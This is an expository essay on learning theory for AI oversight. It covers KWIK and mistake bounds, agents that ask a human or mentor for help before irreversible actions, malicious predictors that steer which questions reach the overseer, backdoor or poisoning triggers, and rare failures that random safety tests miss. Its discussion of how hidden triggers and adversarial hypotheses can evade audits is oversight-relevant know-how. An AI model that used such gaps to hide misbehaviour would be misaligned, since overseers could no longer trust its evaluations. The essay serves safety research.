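Suppose the right rule is one of M = 1,024 candidates, the auditor's answers are always correct, and claims may arrive in any order, including the worst.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can use *majority vote*. It makes the prediction that most of the surviving rules give, then deletes the rules that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the surviving rules, so at most M/2ᵏ remain after k mistakes. The true rule is never deleted, so the learner makes at most log₂ M = 10 mistakes.

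*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined the KWIK model for learners that must not err. On each input, the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know", and it receives the right answer only in the second case. An answer counts as correct if it is within ε of the truth, which for yes/no decisions means exactly right. The chance of even one incorrect answer in the whole run must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know"s must stay below a fixed limit whatever inputs arrive.

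For a finite class, the learner can answer when all the surviving rules agree and ask when they don't. Each time it asks, at least one surviving rule is wrong and drops out, so it asks at most M − 1 = 1,023 times.

The 10 refers to mistakes and the 1,023 to audits. Majority vote can delete wrong rules only if someone tells the learner about its mistakes. A customer who is wrongly refused will probably complain, but a fraudster who is wrongly paid won't, so the retailer might have to audit every decision to be sure of stopping at ten mistakes. The KWIK learner doesn't need anyone to check the claims it answers.

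The worst case of 1,023 occurs in ordinary classes, such as 1,024 thresholds when claims arrive in rising order of amount. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives a general condition: the limit of M − 1 can't be improved if, in every group of two or more rules from the class, some input separates one rule from all the others.

Rules that require some unknown subset of ten facts are just as bad. Suppose the right rule requires all ten, and the claims with the fewest facts arrive first. A claim with only a receipt and an old account might still deserve approval, because a rule that requires exactly those two facts would have rejected every earlier claim. A learner that must not err therefore has to ask about all 1,023 combinations in which a fact is missing. A learner that may err can reject whenever it is unsure. Each wrongful rejection shows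 that at least one more fact isn't required, so there can be at most ten. Li, Littman and Walsh note that for similar rules on n facts, which may also require some facts to be false, n + 1 mistakes are enough, but a KWIK learner may have to ask at least on the order of 2^(n/2) times.

Other classes require far fewer questions. For yes/no rules with correct answers, the worst-case number of questions equals the eluder dimension, because the learner must ask exactly when earlier answers don't settle an input. For the 1,024 parity rules, that number is ten. The number of questions also depends on the order of the inputs. CAL uses the same test to decide when to ask, but it rarely needs to ask when the rule is a threshold and the claims are random.

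Li, Littman and Walsh show why a learner might want to track what it knows even when mistakes do little harm. In their example, an agent repeatedly travels across a network of roads. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. An agent that takes the middle route and fits plausible weights to what it sees will estimate that route at 13 and the top route at 14. It will take the middle route forever, although the top route really costs 12. A KWIK agent can work out that its observations don't determine the cost of one road on the top route, so it tries that road. With d features and exact observations, it takes a bad route at most d times, because each bad route gives it a new independent equation for the weights.

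A system that must know when to ask needs more queries when the answers are noisy. To learn one unknown probability to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, the algorithm makes 185 queries. For linear functions with noisy answers, the bound on its queries grows as d³/ε⁴, compared with d/ε² for an overseer who chooses the queries.

### What a few mistakes buy

Sayedi and colleagues studied learners between these extremes, which are allowed a small number of mistakes, k. With k = 1 and M = 1,024, the learner can ask whenever at least 32 of the surviving rules disagree with the majority, and otherwise follow the majority. Each question removes at least 32 rules, so the learner asks at most 32 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and the learner can then switch to the KWIK method, which needs at most 30 more questions. Adjusting the cut-off as the list shrinks reduces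 the total to about √(2M), or 45 questions.

For general k, they prove a limit of (k + 1) × M^(1/(k+1)) questions.

| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed for 1,024 rules |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | about 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to try every floor in turn, but a second egg lets them skip many floors at a time.

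Allowing one mistake therefore saves 978 questions in the worst case, and allowing a second saves only about 15 more. Allowing the first is worthwhile if it only leads to a refund, but the mistake could happen on any claim. As with majority vote, the saving also requires someone to notice the mistake.

These methods count surviving rules, which is impossible for very large classes, but some classes allow a shortcut. Suppose a claim should be rejected if it shows any of an unknown set of warning signs, drawn from 100 candidates. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, but the learner can track the 100 signs instead. It asks when the outcome depends on a single unresolved sign, and rejects when two or more unresolved signs are present. Each question settles one sign and each wrongful rejection clears at least two, so the number of questions plus twice the number of mistakes never exceeds 100.

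### Reliable prediction

*Reliable prediction*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, proposes the same division of labour for powerful systems. A system that predicts human answers should either predict reliably or indicate that it might be wrong. When it indicates that it might be wrong, a human answers and the system learns from the answer. The article limits this proposal to facts that people can verify, such as what a person will do over a short period. It argues that most guarantees in learning theory are too weak when inputs can change and one wrong prediction can be catastrophic.

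Its example has 100 experts, one of them good, who each give a probability for the human's answer. If all the experts with good records are within ε of each other, the system gives one of their predictions. If not, it asks the human and adjusts the experts' scores. A single answer rarely shows which probability is right, so the system can need far more than 99 questions. If one expert always gives 60% and another always gives 50%, and the first is right, it takes about 230 answers on average for the first expert to become 100 times as credible as the second.

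A system that always asked would be perfectly reliable but useless, so the proposal must limit the number of questions. Arbital concedes that such limits are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small set of experts or a class of linear predictors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* raises the same objection and, like Kosoy, warns that the true model will lie outside the class of models the system considers.

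Under the KWIK definition, the limit on questions should hold even then, but the answers no longer have to be accurate. A learner that has stopped asking may therefore be wrong, as CAL can be. Taylor and colleagues discuss a version of KWIK that handles some of these cases, but the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear functions.

### When the predictor is opaque

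A large neural network takes a question and returns probabilities, without listing the hypotheses behind them. In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether such a predictor's output could help choose which questions a human should answer.

In the full version of the problem, a system predicts a human's answers to N = 100,000 questions every day, and the human has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. The questions come from the same distribution each day. The aim is to choose which question the human answers so as to minimize the number of bad days, even if the predictor's errors are adversarial.

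Christiano measures prediction errors by *log loss*. If a predictor gave probability q to the answer that the human then gives, its loss is log₂(1/q) bits, which is 0 for a confident correct prediction and 1 for a coin toss. The problem makes two assumptions:

1. Some good predictor makes acceptable predictions, and so does any predictor whose expected loss over a day is less than 1 bit above the good one's.
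2. Over any sequence of answers, the system's total loss is at most R bits above the good predictor's. In the example, R = 10.

R limits the system's total extra loss over its whole lifetime. Suppose the system averages the predictions of 1,024 models that start with equal weight, and one of them is good. The average always gives the actual answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the good model gives them, so the system's total loss never exceeds the good model's by more than log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

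The simplest strategy is to pick the human's question at random. On a bad day, the system's expected loss over all N questions is at least 1 bit too high, so the expected excess on a random question is at least 1/N. The total excess can't exceed R, so the expected number of bad days is at most N × R. In this example, that limit is a million days, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano conjectured that no strategy can guarantee fewer than min{2ᴿ, N} bad days, or about 1,000 here. The difficult case is a set of equally likely models that each make one prediction that the others don't, like a hidden-exception class. Christiano would have been happy with any guarantee that doesn't depend on N.

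Random checks do so badly because an error can persist in situations that the human rarely or never sees. The forum post gives the example of a predictor that puts 50% on the intended model of the world and 50% on its observations coming from a simulation controlled by an adversary. The second hypothesis might predict different answers in only a few strategically chosen situations, and a single human answer in any of them would eliminate it. R is only 1 bit here, but random checking cannot guarantee fewer than 100,000 bad days.

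### Why a list of hypotheses helps

If the predictor keeps an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, and good ones have at least 1/1,000 of the weight, the human can answer the most contested question each day. When hypotheses give definite yes/no answers, the most contested question is the one where the less-supported answer has the most weight.

On a bad day, the system gets a question wrong that the good hypotheses get right. The good hypotheses hold at least 1/1,000 of the original weight, and the system followed the heavier side, so each side of that question has at least 1/1,000. The most contested question is at least as evenly divided, so either answer from the human eliminates at least 1/1,000 of the original weight. The good hypotheses always survive, so there can be at most 999 bad days.

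With an opaque predictor, the overseer can't see how the weight is divided among hypotheses. A prediction of 50% may mean that two hypotheses disagree, or that every hypothesis expects the human to toss a coin. Either way, the predictor has a log loss of 1 bit when the human answers. If the two hypotheses disagreed, the answer rules one of them out. If they all expected a coin toss, the good predictor would have had the same loss, and the answer doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart.

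The useful questions to ask are those that the system answers worse than a good predictor would, but the overseer doesn't have a good predictor to compare it with. If the system instead searches for questions that it will answer badly, many of them will be questions that any predictor would answer badly. Christiano found that none of the standard ways of choosing queries seemed to work in the worst case.

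Asking a model whether it knows the answer is unreliable. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than a fifth of cases.

### Answers that depend on other answers

Christiano also posed a harder version for systems that help a person break questions down. Suppose someone has to estimate how many prime numbers have 100 binary digits. They might ask the system how many begin with 10 and how many begin with 11, then add the two answers. To predict what a person would say about those that begin with 10, the system has to predict the answers for those that begin with 100 and 101, and so on.

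There is one such question for every string of up to 100 binary digits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions. The system will never face most of them in a day. But suppose it would give an absurdly high count for primes that begin with 100100, and can predict this. Its prediction for 10010 will then also be too high, and the error can spread up to the original question. The day therefore counts as bad if any prediction in the tree would be bad.

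Random checking would allow about 2.5 × 10³¹ bad days. A guarantee of 2ᴿ would still allow about 1,000, because it doesn't depend on the number of questions, but there are too many questions to find the most contested one by trying each. Christiano thought this version seemed much harder to solve. If it proved impossible, that would be a real challenge to the plan to build a capable system by having it imitate a person who can consult the system.

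### Progress since the problem was posed

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* warns that if a system searches for contested questions, a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a bizarre one to put it in front of the human and cause harm. The scheme instead takes questions as they arise, so a bad predictor can wait for a suitable question but can't invent one. It asks the human only when predictors with good records disagree.

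The scheme's predictors may disagree when the system can't wait for an answer. The suggested remedy is to forecast which questions will come up and settle disputes in advance, using a search too weak to find questions that a predictor has designed. The scheme also needs a human available at every disagreement, while Christiano's problem allows one answer a day.

Later discussion produced a compromise between majority vote and KWIK. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of at least t, and the malicious hypotheses have a combined weight of at most b. The system answers if one side outweighs the other by more than b, or if no hypotheses are left on the other side. Otherwise it asks. If the lead is more than b, the chosen answer would have won without the malicious hypotheses.

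When the system asks, the two sides have almost equal weight, so each answer roughly halves the remaining weight until it is close to b. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis, with a weight of at least t. The total number of questions is about log₂(1/b) + 2b/t. With t = 2⁻²⁰ and b = 2⁻¹⁴, that is about 140, while the KWIK method could need a million.

This works only if the mistakes of an honest majority are harmless and b isn't vastly larger than t. Nobody knows how to establish the second condition. A hypothesis designed to mislead could have a simpler description than the true one, and b/t could then be astronomically large. The method also needs a list of hypotheses, but a large network typically amounts to running just one.

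Other researchers have tried to do without the list. The MIRI talk describes a system with a prior Q over possible answers, where the right prior, P, is unknown. The talk assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that Q gives every possibility at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. Q's total log loss is then at most log₂ k bits higher than P's, so k = 1,024 corresponds to R = 10. According to MIRI, early results suggested that a system could sometimes do well under this assumption while avoiding catastrophic behaviour.

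Taylor and colleagues suggest a system that keeps a joint distribution over the answers to all possible queries, which could separate the two kinds of 50% prediction. Seeing one answer should change the predictor's estimates for related questions if it was unsure what the human thinks, but not if the answer was a coin toss. Reasoning with the full distribution is intractable, so the guarantee would have to hold for an approximation. None of these proposals solves the tree-structured version.

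### Can anyone predict how many mistakes a model will make?

In a 2025 paper, *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky use mistake bounds to study whether one can predict how safely a language model will respond to requests that it should refuse. They treat the model as an online learner that, as it writes a response, classifies each candidate token by whether it belongs in the safest response. Each wrong classification counts as a mistake. The best worst-case guarantee on the number of mistakes is then the Littlestone dimension of the class of safe responses.

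Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this dimension to within an arbitrary constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can predict whether a response will be safe before the model produces it. They also see an advantage, which they call "safety symmetry". Attackers who can only send prompts and check whether particular tokens belong to safe responses face the same difficulty, so they can't predictably break the model's safeguards.

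The hardness result applies only to computing the exact worst-case number for arbitrary classes, but majority vote gives an upper limit of log₂ M for any finite class. Because of this limit, the dimension can be computed in *quasi-polynomial* time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that the hardness is only quasi-polynomial, but argue that it is enough to stop attackers when the class is large.

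The comparison with online learning is also strained. An online learner finds out whether each prediction was right, but a model gets no corrections while it writes a response. And an overseer doesn't need the Littlestone dimension to predict how often a finished model will fail, since random checks can measure that directly.

An attacker doesn't need it either, because one working prompt is enough and attackers can find it by trial and error. The paper cites automated searches that find such prompts, some of which work on several models.

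Its experiments are a handful of prompts about a harmless question, whose right answer is a sentence from a computer science paper. When the researchers attached that paper, they correctly predicted that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash would begin their answers with the sentence. When they gave GPT-4o a false hint instead, it answered wrongly. They took the mistake bound from the length of the sentence, 13 tokens for GPT-4o, and did not count the model's errors. The researchers accept that the tests show that someone who knows the safe answer can steer a model towards or away from it. They also accept that the symmetry fails if attackers have poisoned the training data, because the attackers then know which trigger produces unsafe responses and the auditors don't.

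## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

Majority vote makes at most ten mistakes on a class of 1,024 rules. That is a good guarantee if a mistake means one wrongly paid refund, but not if the first mistake can bankrupt the retailer. Most guarantees for systems that learn while they act have this weakness. They limit *regret*, how much worse a system does over T rounds than a reference such as the best available policy. The usual goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T. With regret of √T, a system could make 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds and still count as a success, because its average performance approaches that of the reference.

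Trial and error can't teach a system to avoid a fatal mistake. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. A system that doesn't know which is which has to guess, and nothing it learns from a wrong guess can help it. Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the system restarts at regular intervals. Others measure regret from wherever the system has ended up, so a system already in a trap counts as doing as well as possible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to approach the best behaviour in every environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

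When mistakes cannot be undone, a learner cannot safely discover dangers by trial and error, but it can ask a person who already knows them. The KWIK learner does this safely, but it may have to ask about almost every input. Deleting the rules that give a wrong answer fails if the person sometimes chooses differently in the same situation.

### A cautious imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system that learns to act as a human demonstrator would, in a world that never restarts. It starts with a list of policies that the demonstrator might be following. Each policy gives the probability of every action after any history of events, and each has a prior weight. At every step, the imitator does the following:

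1. It ranks the policies by their current weight and takes seriously each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any policy in this set gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose, and then updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

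Suppose the imitator has three plausible policies for handling a refund claim. They approve it with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%, and otherwise reject it. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it approves the claim with probability 30% and rejects it with probability 10%. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 60%.

As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the set, the probability that the imitator takes a given action unaided is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it. The imitator therefore never takes an action unaided that the demonstrator would never take. If the true policy has prior weight w, it stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to 0.05w keeps the chance of losing this protection to at most 5%, but the designers must estimate w without knowing the true policy.

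Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, and let A be the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected value of the sum of θ_t³ over all time is at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

A step where the imitator has a 50% chance of asking for help adds 0.125 to this sum, while a step with a 1% chance adds only a millionth. The imitator may therefore keep asking forever, but less and less often.

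The size of the policy class affects the bound through w. With M equally likely policies, w is 1/M, and α has to shrink in proportion to w, so the bound grows as M⁴. Doubling the number of policies therefore multiplies the bound by 16. For 1,024 policies, two actions and α = 0.05w, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁷, which would allow the system to ask a question at every one of the first 4 × 10¹⁷ steps.

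Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether anyone can improve it. They suggest starting with a run of questions to raise the weight of the true policy. That works well if many policies disagree with the true one early on, but badly if each departs from it at a different step, as in a hidden-exception class.

The imitator's protection is also weaker over many steps. At each step, the total probability of an action, including when the imitator gets it by asking, is at most 1 + θ_t times its probability under the demonstrator. These factors multiply, so a chain of events very unlikely under the demonstrator can become much more likely. Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting probability, provided that the world reacts the same way whoever acts. But if the demonstrator would cause a disaster with probability p, this limit shrinks only with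 the cube of a logarithm of 1/p. In the example with 1,024 policies, the limit is still far above 100% when p is one in a billion, so it gives no protection.

The imitator did much better in a simulation than these bounds suggest. In the simulation, the demonstrator works for a travel agency and specifies restaurants for three clients by answering four yes/no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the demonstrator says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one.

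With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked 487 ± 53 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in only three-eighths of the steps, so it asked about roughly 4% of their requests. It was still cautious at step 1,000 of one run, when the policies it was considering gave one specification probabilities from 11% to 44%, and it used the lowest.

For this simulation, the theorem's bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it doesn't explain the low number of questions. A better explanation is that every request is evidence about four of the twelve unknown probabilities, and each of those has only three possible values. The list of candidate policies also includes the demonstrator's true policy, which would be unlikely if the demonstrator were a real person. Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the list contains only a close approximation.

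### Why a mentor and a similarity measure aren't enough

Updating weights over a realistic class of policies usually takes too much computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead let the agent judge whether an input resembles one it has already asked about. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ_t(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the agent takes action y on input x, given no earlier catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the aim is for it to approach zero as T grows. The agent never observes μ_t, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happens.

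To let the agent learn from similar cases, Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on input x. For some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If a mentor has shown the agent what to do on one input, copying that action on a nearby input can be only slightly more dangerous than asking again.

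Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret approaches 1 if the number of questions grows more slowly than T. In that worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, chosen independently of the other sections, so an answer in one section cannot be used to infer the right action in another. The right action is safe throughout its section. The wrong one is safe at the edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as large as local generalization allows.

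Suppose L = 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent faces a million random inputs but asks only 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, so the agent has to guess there and takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, but together they leave the agent about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding it. As T increases, the number of sections in the proof grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T.

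In this proof, the mentor's policy can follow any pattern of actions across the sections, so the VC dimension of the policy class equals the number of sections and grows without limit. An agent can do better only if the policy class is less expressive.

### Following a learner, but asking about unfamiliar inputs

Two conditions are known to make the class simple enough. The first is a finite Littlestone dimension, which works for any sequence of inputs. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force, and it equals the greatest depth of a tree that has an input at each branching point. The answer to each input determines the next input, and every possible sequence of answers must fit some function in the class. The adversary forces a mistake at each level by following the tree downwards and declaring each of the learner's predictions wrong.

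For thresholds, the deepest tree is a binary search. If the threshold can be any real number, the search can continue forever and the dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is 1.

The second condition is a finite VC dimension together with *smooth* inputs. Inputs are smooth when the adversary chooses a distribution for each input instead of the input itself, and no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution, such as the uniform one. With σ = 0.1, no region can be more than ten times as likely. This stops the adversary from aiming ever more precisely at the gap where the threshold must lie.

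Under either condition, Plaut and colleagues combine Hedge, a standard online learner, with a test of whether the input is familiar. Hedge gives each policy a weight, picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight and proposes that policy's action. The agent asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds, and Hedge lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. The agent also asks the mentor when the current input is not close enough to any earlier input on which it asked and the mentor took the proposed action. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

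Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. If "close enough" means within a distance r, each mistake adds at most Lr of risk. For inputs with k dimensions, Plaut and colleagues choose r to shrink as T^(−2/(2k+1)), while the number of mistakes grows as T^(1/(2k+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Multiplying r by the number of mistakes gives a regret of order T^(−1/(2k+1)). The system asks on the order of T^((4k+1)/(4k+2)) questions.

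| Input dimension k | Questions in 1,000,000 rounds | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

The table also ignores constants and logarithms. Doubling the VC or Littlestone dimension d at most doubles the bounds, because d only multiplies them. The input dimension has a much larger effect because it appears in the exponent. Covering a k-dimensional space with examples spaced r apart takes about (1/r)ᵏ questions. With ten dimensions, the regret in the table falls to 0.01 only when T reaches 10⁴², and even then the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

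For one-dimensional inputs, Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants, which works even if an adversary chooses the inputs. It divides the range into g buckets per unit of length, asks the mentor once in each bucket that receives an input, and repeats that answer for later inputs in the bucket. After T/g inputs have landed in a bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again where necessary. If the inputs span one unit and the mentor's action changes at a single threshold, the algorithm asks at most 5g questions and its regret is at most 4LT/g². With L = 1, a million rounds and g = 20,000, it asks at most 100,000 questions and its regret is at most 0.01. A KWIK learner might have to ask in every round, because it must be sure of the right action even next to the threshold, where a mistake would do almost no harm.

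### When similar inputs need opposite actions

All these results depend on local generalization, which can fail where a mistake is most dangerous. Suppose the retailer's assistant also pays suppliers, and a fraudster registers an email address one letter away from that of a supplier the mentor has paid before. If the agent measures distance by spelling, the fraudster's invoice looks familiar, so if Hedge proposes paying it, the agent pays without asking. If the two addresses are 0.001 apart and the payment is certain to ruin the retailer, L must be at least 1,000, which makes the bound on regret at least 1,000 times as high as with L = 1.

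Plaut and colleagues argue that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to learning. They also show that local generalization holds if the mentor always takes the safest action and the danger of each action changes gradually with the input, which is a more familiar assumption. The distance can reflect any encoding of the situation. The agent only needs to know how far the current input is from the nearest relevant question, not the encoding or L.

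*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good encoding would place them far apart. Similarly, the retailer could compare email addresses by owner instead of spelling.

This reply shifts much of the difficulty to defining distance. A distance measure that separates the fraudster from the supplier already contains the knowledge the mentor was supposed to provide. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its algorithm needs perfect distances, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and that such detection remains a major open problem.

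Some assumption of this kind is necessary, however. If any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the agent must avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that this can be impossible even with random inputs and a finite VC dimension. For example, a rule might reject a single band of amounts. If that band covers one ten-thousandth of all inputs, 1,000 questions will probably miss it, but a million random inputs will include about 100 that fall in it.

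### Irreversible actions in pursuit of a reward

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds a reward and lets each action change which states the agent reaches later. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent falls into a trap in the first round, every reward it misses afterwards counts against it.

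The proof builds the agent in three stages:

1. It converts a learner that sees every right answer into one that asks at random in a chosen share of rounds.
2. It adds the familiarity test, which limits the total risk of catastrophe.
3. It shows that an agent with a low enough risk of catastrophe must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third stage needs no change to the algorithm. If a version of local generalization holds for the probabilities of the next state, copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes them only slightly. Even if that small change leads the agent to worse states, the agent can lose at most one unit of reward in each later round. The total loss is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound on the added risk.

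Both the number of questions and the lost reward grow as T^((2k+1)/(2k+2)), so their averages per round approach zero. The added risk of catastrophe is of order T^(−1/(2k+2)). Again ignoring constants, a million rounds would require about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues describe these bounds as "only barely sublinear" in high dimensions and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also note that an earlier bound for environments where the agent can recover from any error has the same exponent. The bounds therefore seem to worsen with dimension because the agent has to cover the input space, rather than because mistakes can't be undone.

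Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, from 2019, gives the agent a finite list of N hypotheses instead of a measure of similarity, each describing both how the environment works and how a human advisor behaves. The advisor must be *sane*, meaning that they never take an action that destroys long-term value and that in every state they have at least a small chance of taking the best action. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version required the best action to be the advisor's most likely choice.

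The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a number of rounds. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor has some chance of taking that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe whichever hypothesis is true, because a sane advisor never takes a fatal action. If not, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what happens. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability falls too low, so it has a small risk of discarding the true one.

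Unlike an imitator, this agent can do better than its advisor. An advisor who chose at random among safe actions would earn little reward, but would still show the agent which actions are safe.

If the agent in effect plans over h rounds, its regret grows as h^(3/4) and the number of times it delegates grows as h^(1/4). For a million rounds, h^(1/4) is about 32. Kosoy's worst-case bounds also grow at least as fast as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, this raises the 32 in the delegation bound to about a million, before the other factors. Each doubling of N multiplies Kosoy's bounds by at least 2.8, whereas an extra unit of VC dimension only adds to the bounds of Plaut and colleagues. Kosoy's result also requires a finite number of states.

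### When the expert is noisy

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, study an expert who sometimes gives a wrong answer. An unknown function from a known class determines the probability of each answer. The expert's *margin* on an input is the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. If the expert answers yes 60% of the time and no 40%, the margin is 0.2. The learner aims to match the expert's most likely answer.

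In *selective sampling*, the learner decides whether to ask for each input's label as the input arrives. It first predicts an answer using a function fitted to earlier labels. It then calculates how far any other function that fits those labels reasonably well could differ from the fitted function on the current input. It asks for the label if the difference could be large enough to change the answer.

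Suppose the class has M functions and the margin is always at least 0.2. Leaving out constants and logarithms of T, the learner makes about ln M / 0.2 more errors than it would by always giving the expert's most likely answer. It asks roughly E × ln M / 0.04 questions, where E is the eluder dimension. With M = 1,024, the learner makes about 35 extra errors for any class of this size. It asks about 1,700 questions for parity rules, where E is 10, and about 177,000 for hidden exceptions, where E is about 1,000. If inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, a version of the disagreement coefficient replaces E and can reduce the number of questions.

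A form of the star number gives a lower limit on the questions that any learner with low regret must ask. Sekhari and colleagues describe a class of only √T functions for which a learner that asks fewer than √T questions over T rounds can make at least √T extra errors. For a million rounds, the class has 1,000 functions, so about 10 bits identify one of them, but the learner must ask at least 1,000 questions to guarantee fewer than 1,000 extra errors.

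The method also extends to imitation, where the learner repeatedly carries out a task of H steps. A learner that only studies recordings of a noisy expert can need on the order of 2ᴴ of them, or about a million for a 20-step task. An expert who takes the right action three times in four completes 20 steps without an error only 0.3% of the time, so few recordings show the task done properly. The learner can reduce the dependence on H to roughly H² by asking the expert questions in the states it reaches, if the class is equally complex at each step. The expert needs a clear margin only in states that their own best policy would visit. A human driver can therefore teach the learner even if they are confident only on ordinary roads, and not in emergencies that good driving would avoid.

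This method isn't safe when one mistake is fatal, because the learner acts first and then decides whether to ask. For single decisions, the proof shows that, with high probability, the learner asks in every round where its action differs from the expert's most likely answer. Asking before acting would prevent those errors only if one noisy answer from the expert were reliable enough to act on.

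## Rare failures that tests do not reach

Suppose the refund assistant gets every claim written in Welsh wrong and every other claim right, and one claim in 10,000 is in Welsh. An auditor who draws 1,000 claims at random has a 90% chance of drawing none in Welsh and so finding no errors. If the retailer then buys a chain of shops in north Wales and half its claims arrive in Welsh, the assistant will get half its decisions wrong.

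Better analysis of the same audits would not have helped. If the audited claims contain no Welsh, an assistant that fails on Welsh produces the same record as an otherwise identical one that handles it correctly, so the auditor must draw the same conclusion about both. Statisticians call this a *two-point argument* because it needs only two possible systems.

Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) turned this argument into a bound on how well tests can predict a system's risk in use. Let p be the probability that a test input triggers the bad behaviour, and q the probability that an input in use does. Let the loss gap, L, be how much worse the average outcome is on inputs that trigger the behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The unsafe system's risk in use is then qL higher than the safe one's.

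All n random tests miss the trigger with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When they do, the auditor gives both systems the same estimate. The true values are qL apart, so the two errors add up to at least qL and average at least qL/2. Srivastava's proof counts only whether the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, which gives half as much. For at least one of the two systems,

expected error ≥ (qL/4)(1 − p)ⁿ.

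With p = 0.0001, q = 0.5, L = 1 and n = 1,000, the bound is 0.11, so the auditor's estimate of the error rate will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. The bound stays high until the auditor has run enough tests to encounter the trigger. The auditor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering it, according to the ln(1/δ)/ε formula for random checks.

This happens even though the class contains only two functions, so expressiveness is not the cause. An auditor who thought of the problem could tell the two functions apart with a single claim in Welsh. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that rarely meets snow in testing and then goes to a customer in a snowy region. Here too, testers could test for snow if they thought of it.

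### When the auditor can choose the tests

Choosing the tests doesn't help if the auditor has no idea what the trigger is. Srivastava models this by giving every possible input a random number between 0 and 1 and letting the system misbehave wherever the number is below p. The triggers then follow no pattern. Each new query has the same chance p of hitting one, however carefully the auditor picks it, so n queries find a trigger with probability at most np. The resulting bound is

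expected error ≥ (pL/4)(1 − np).

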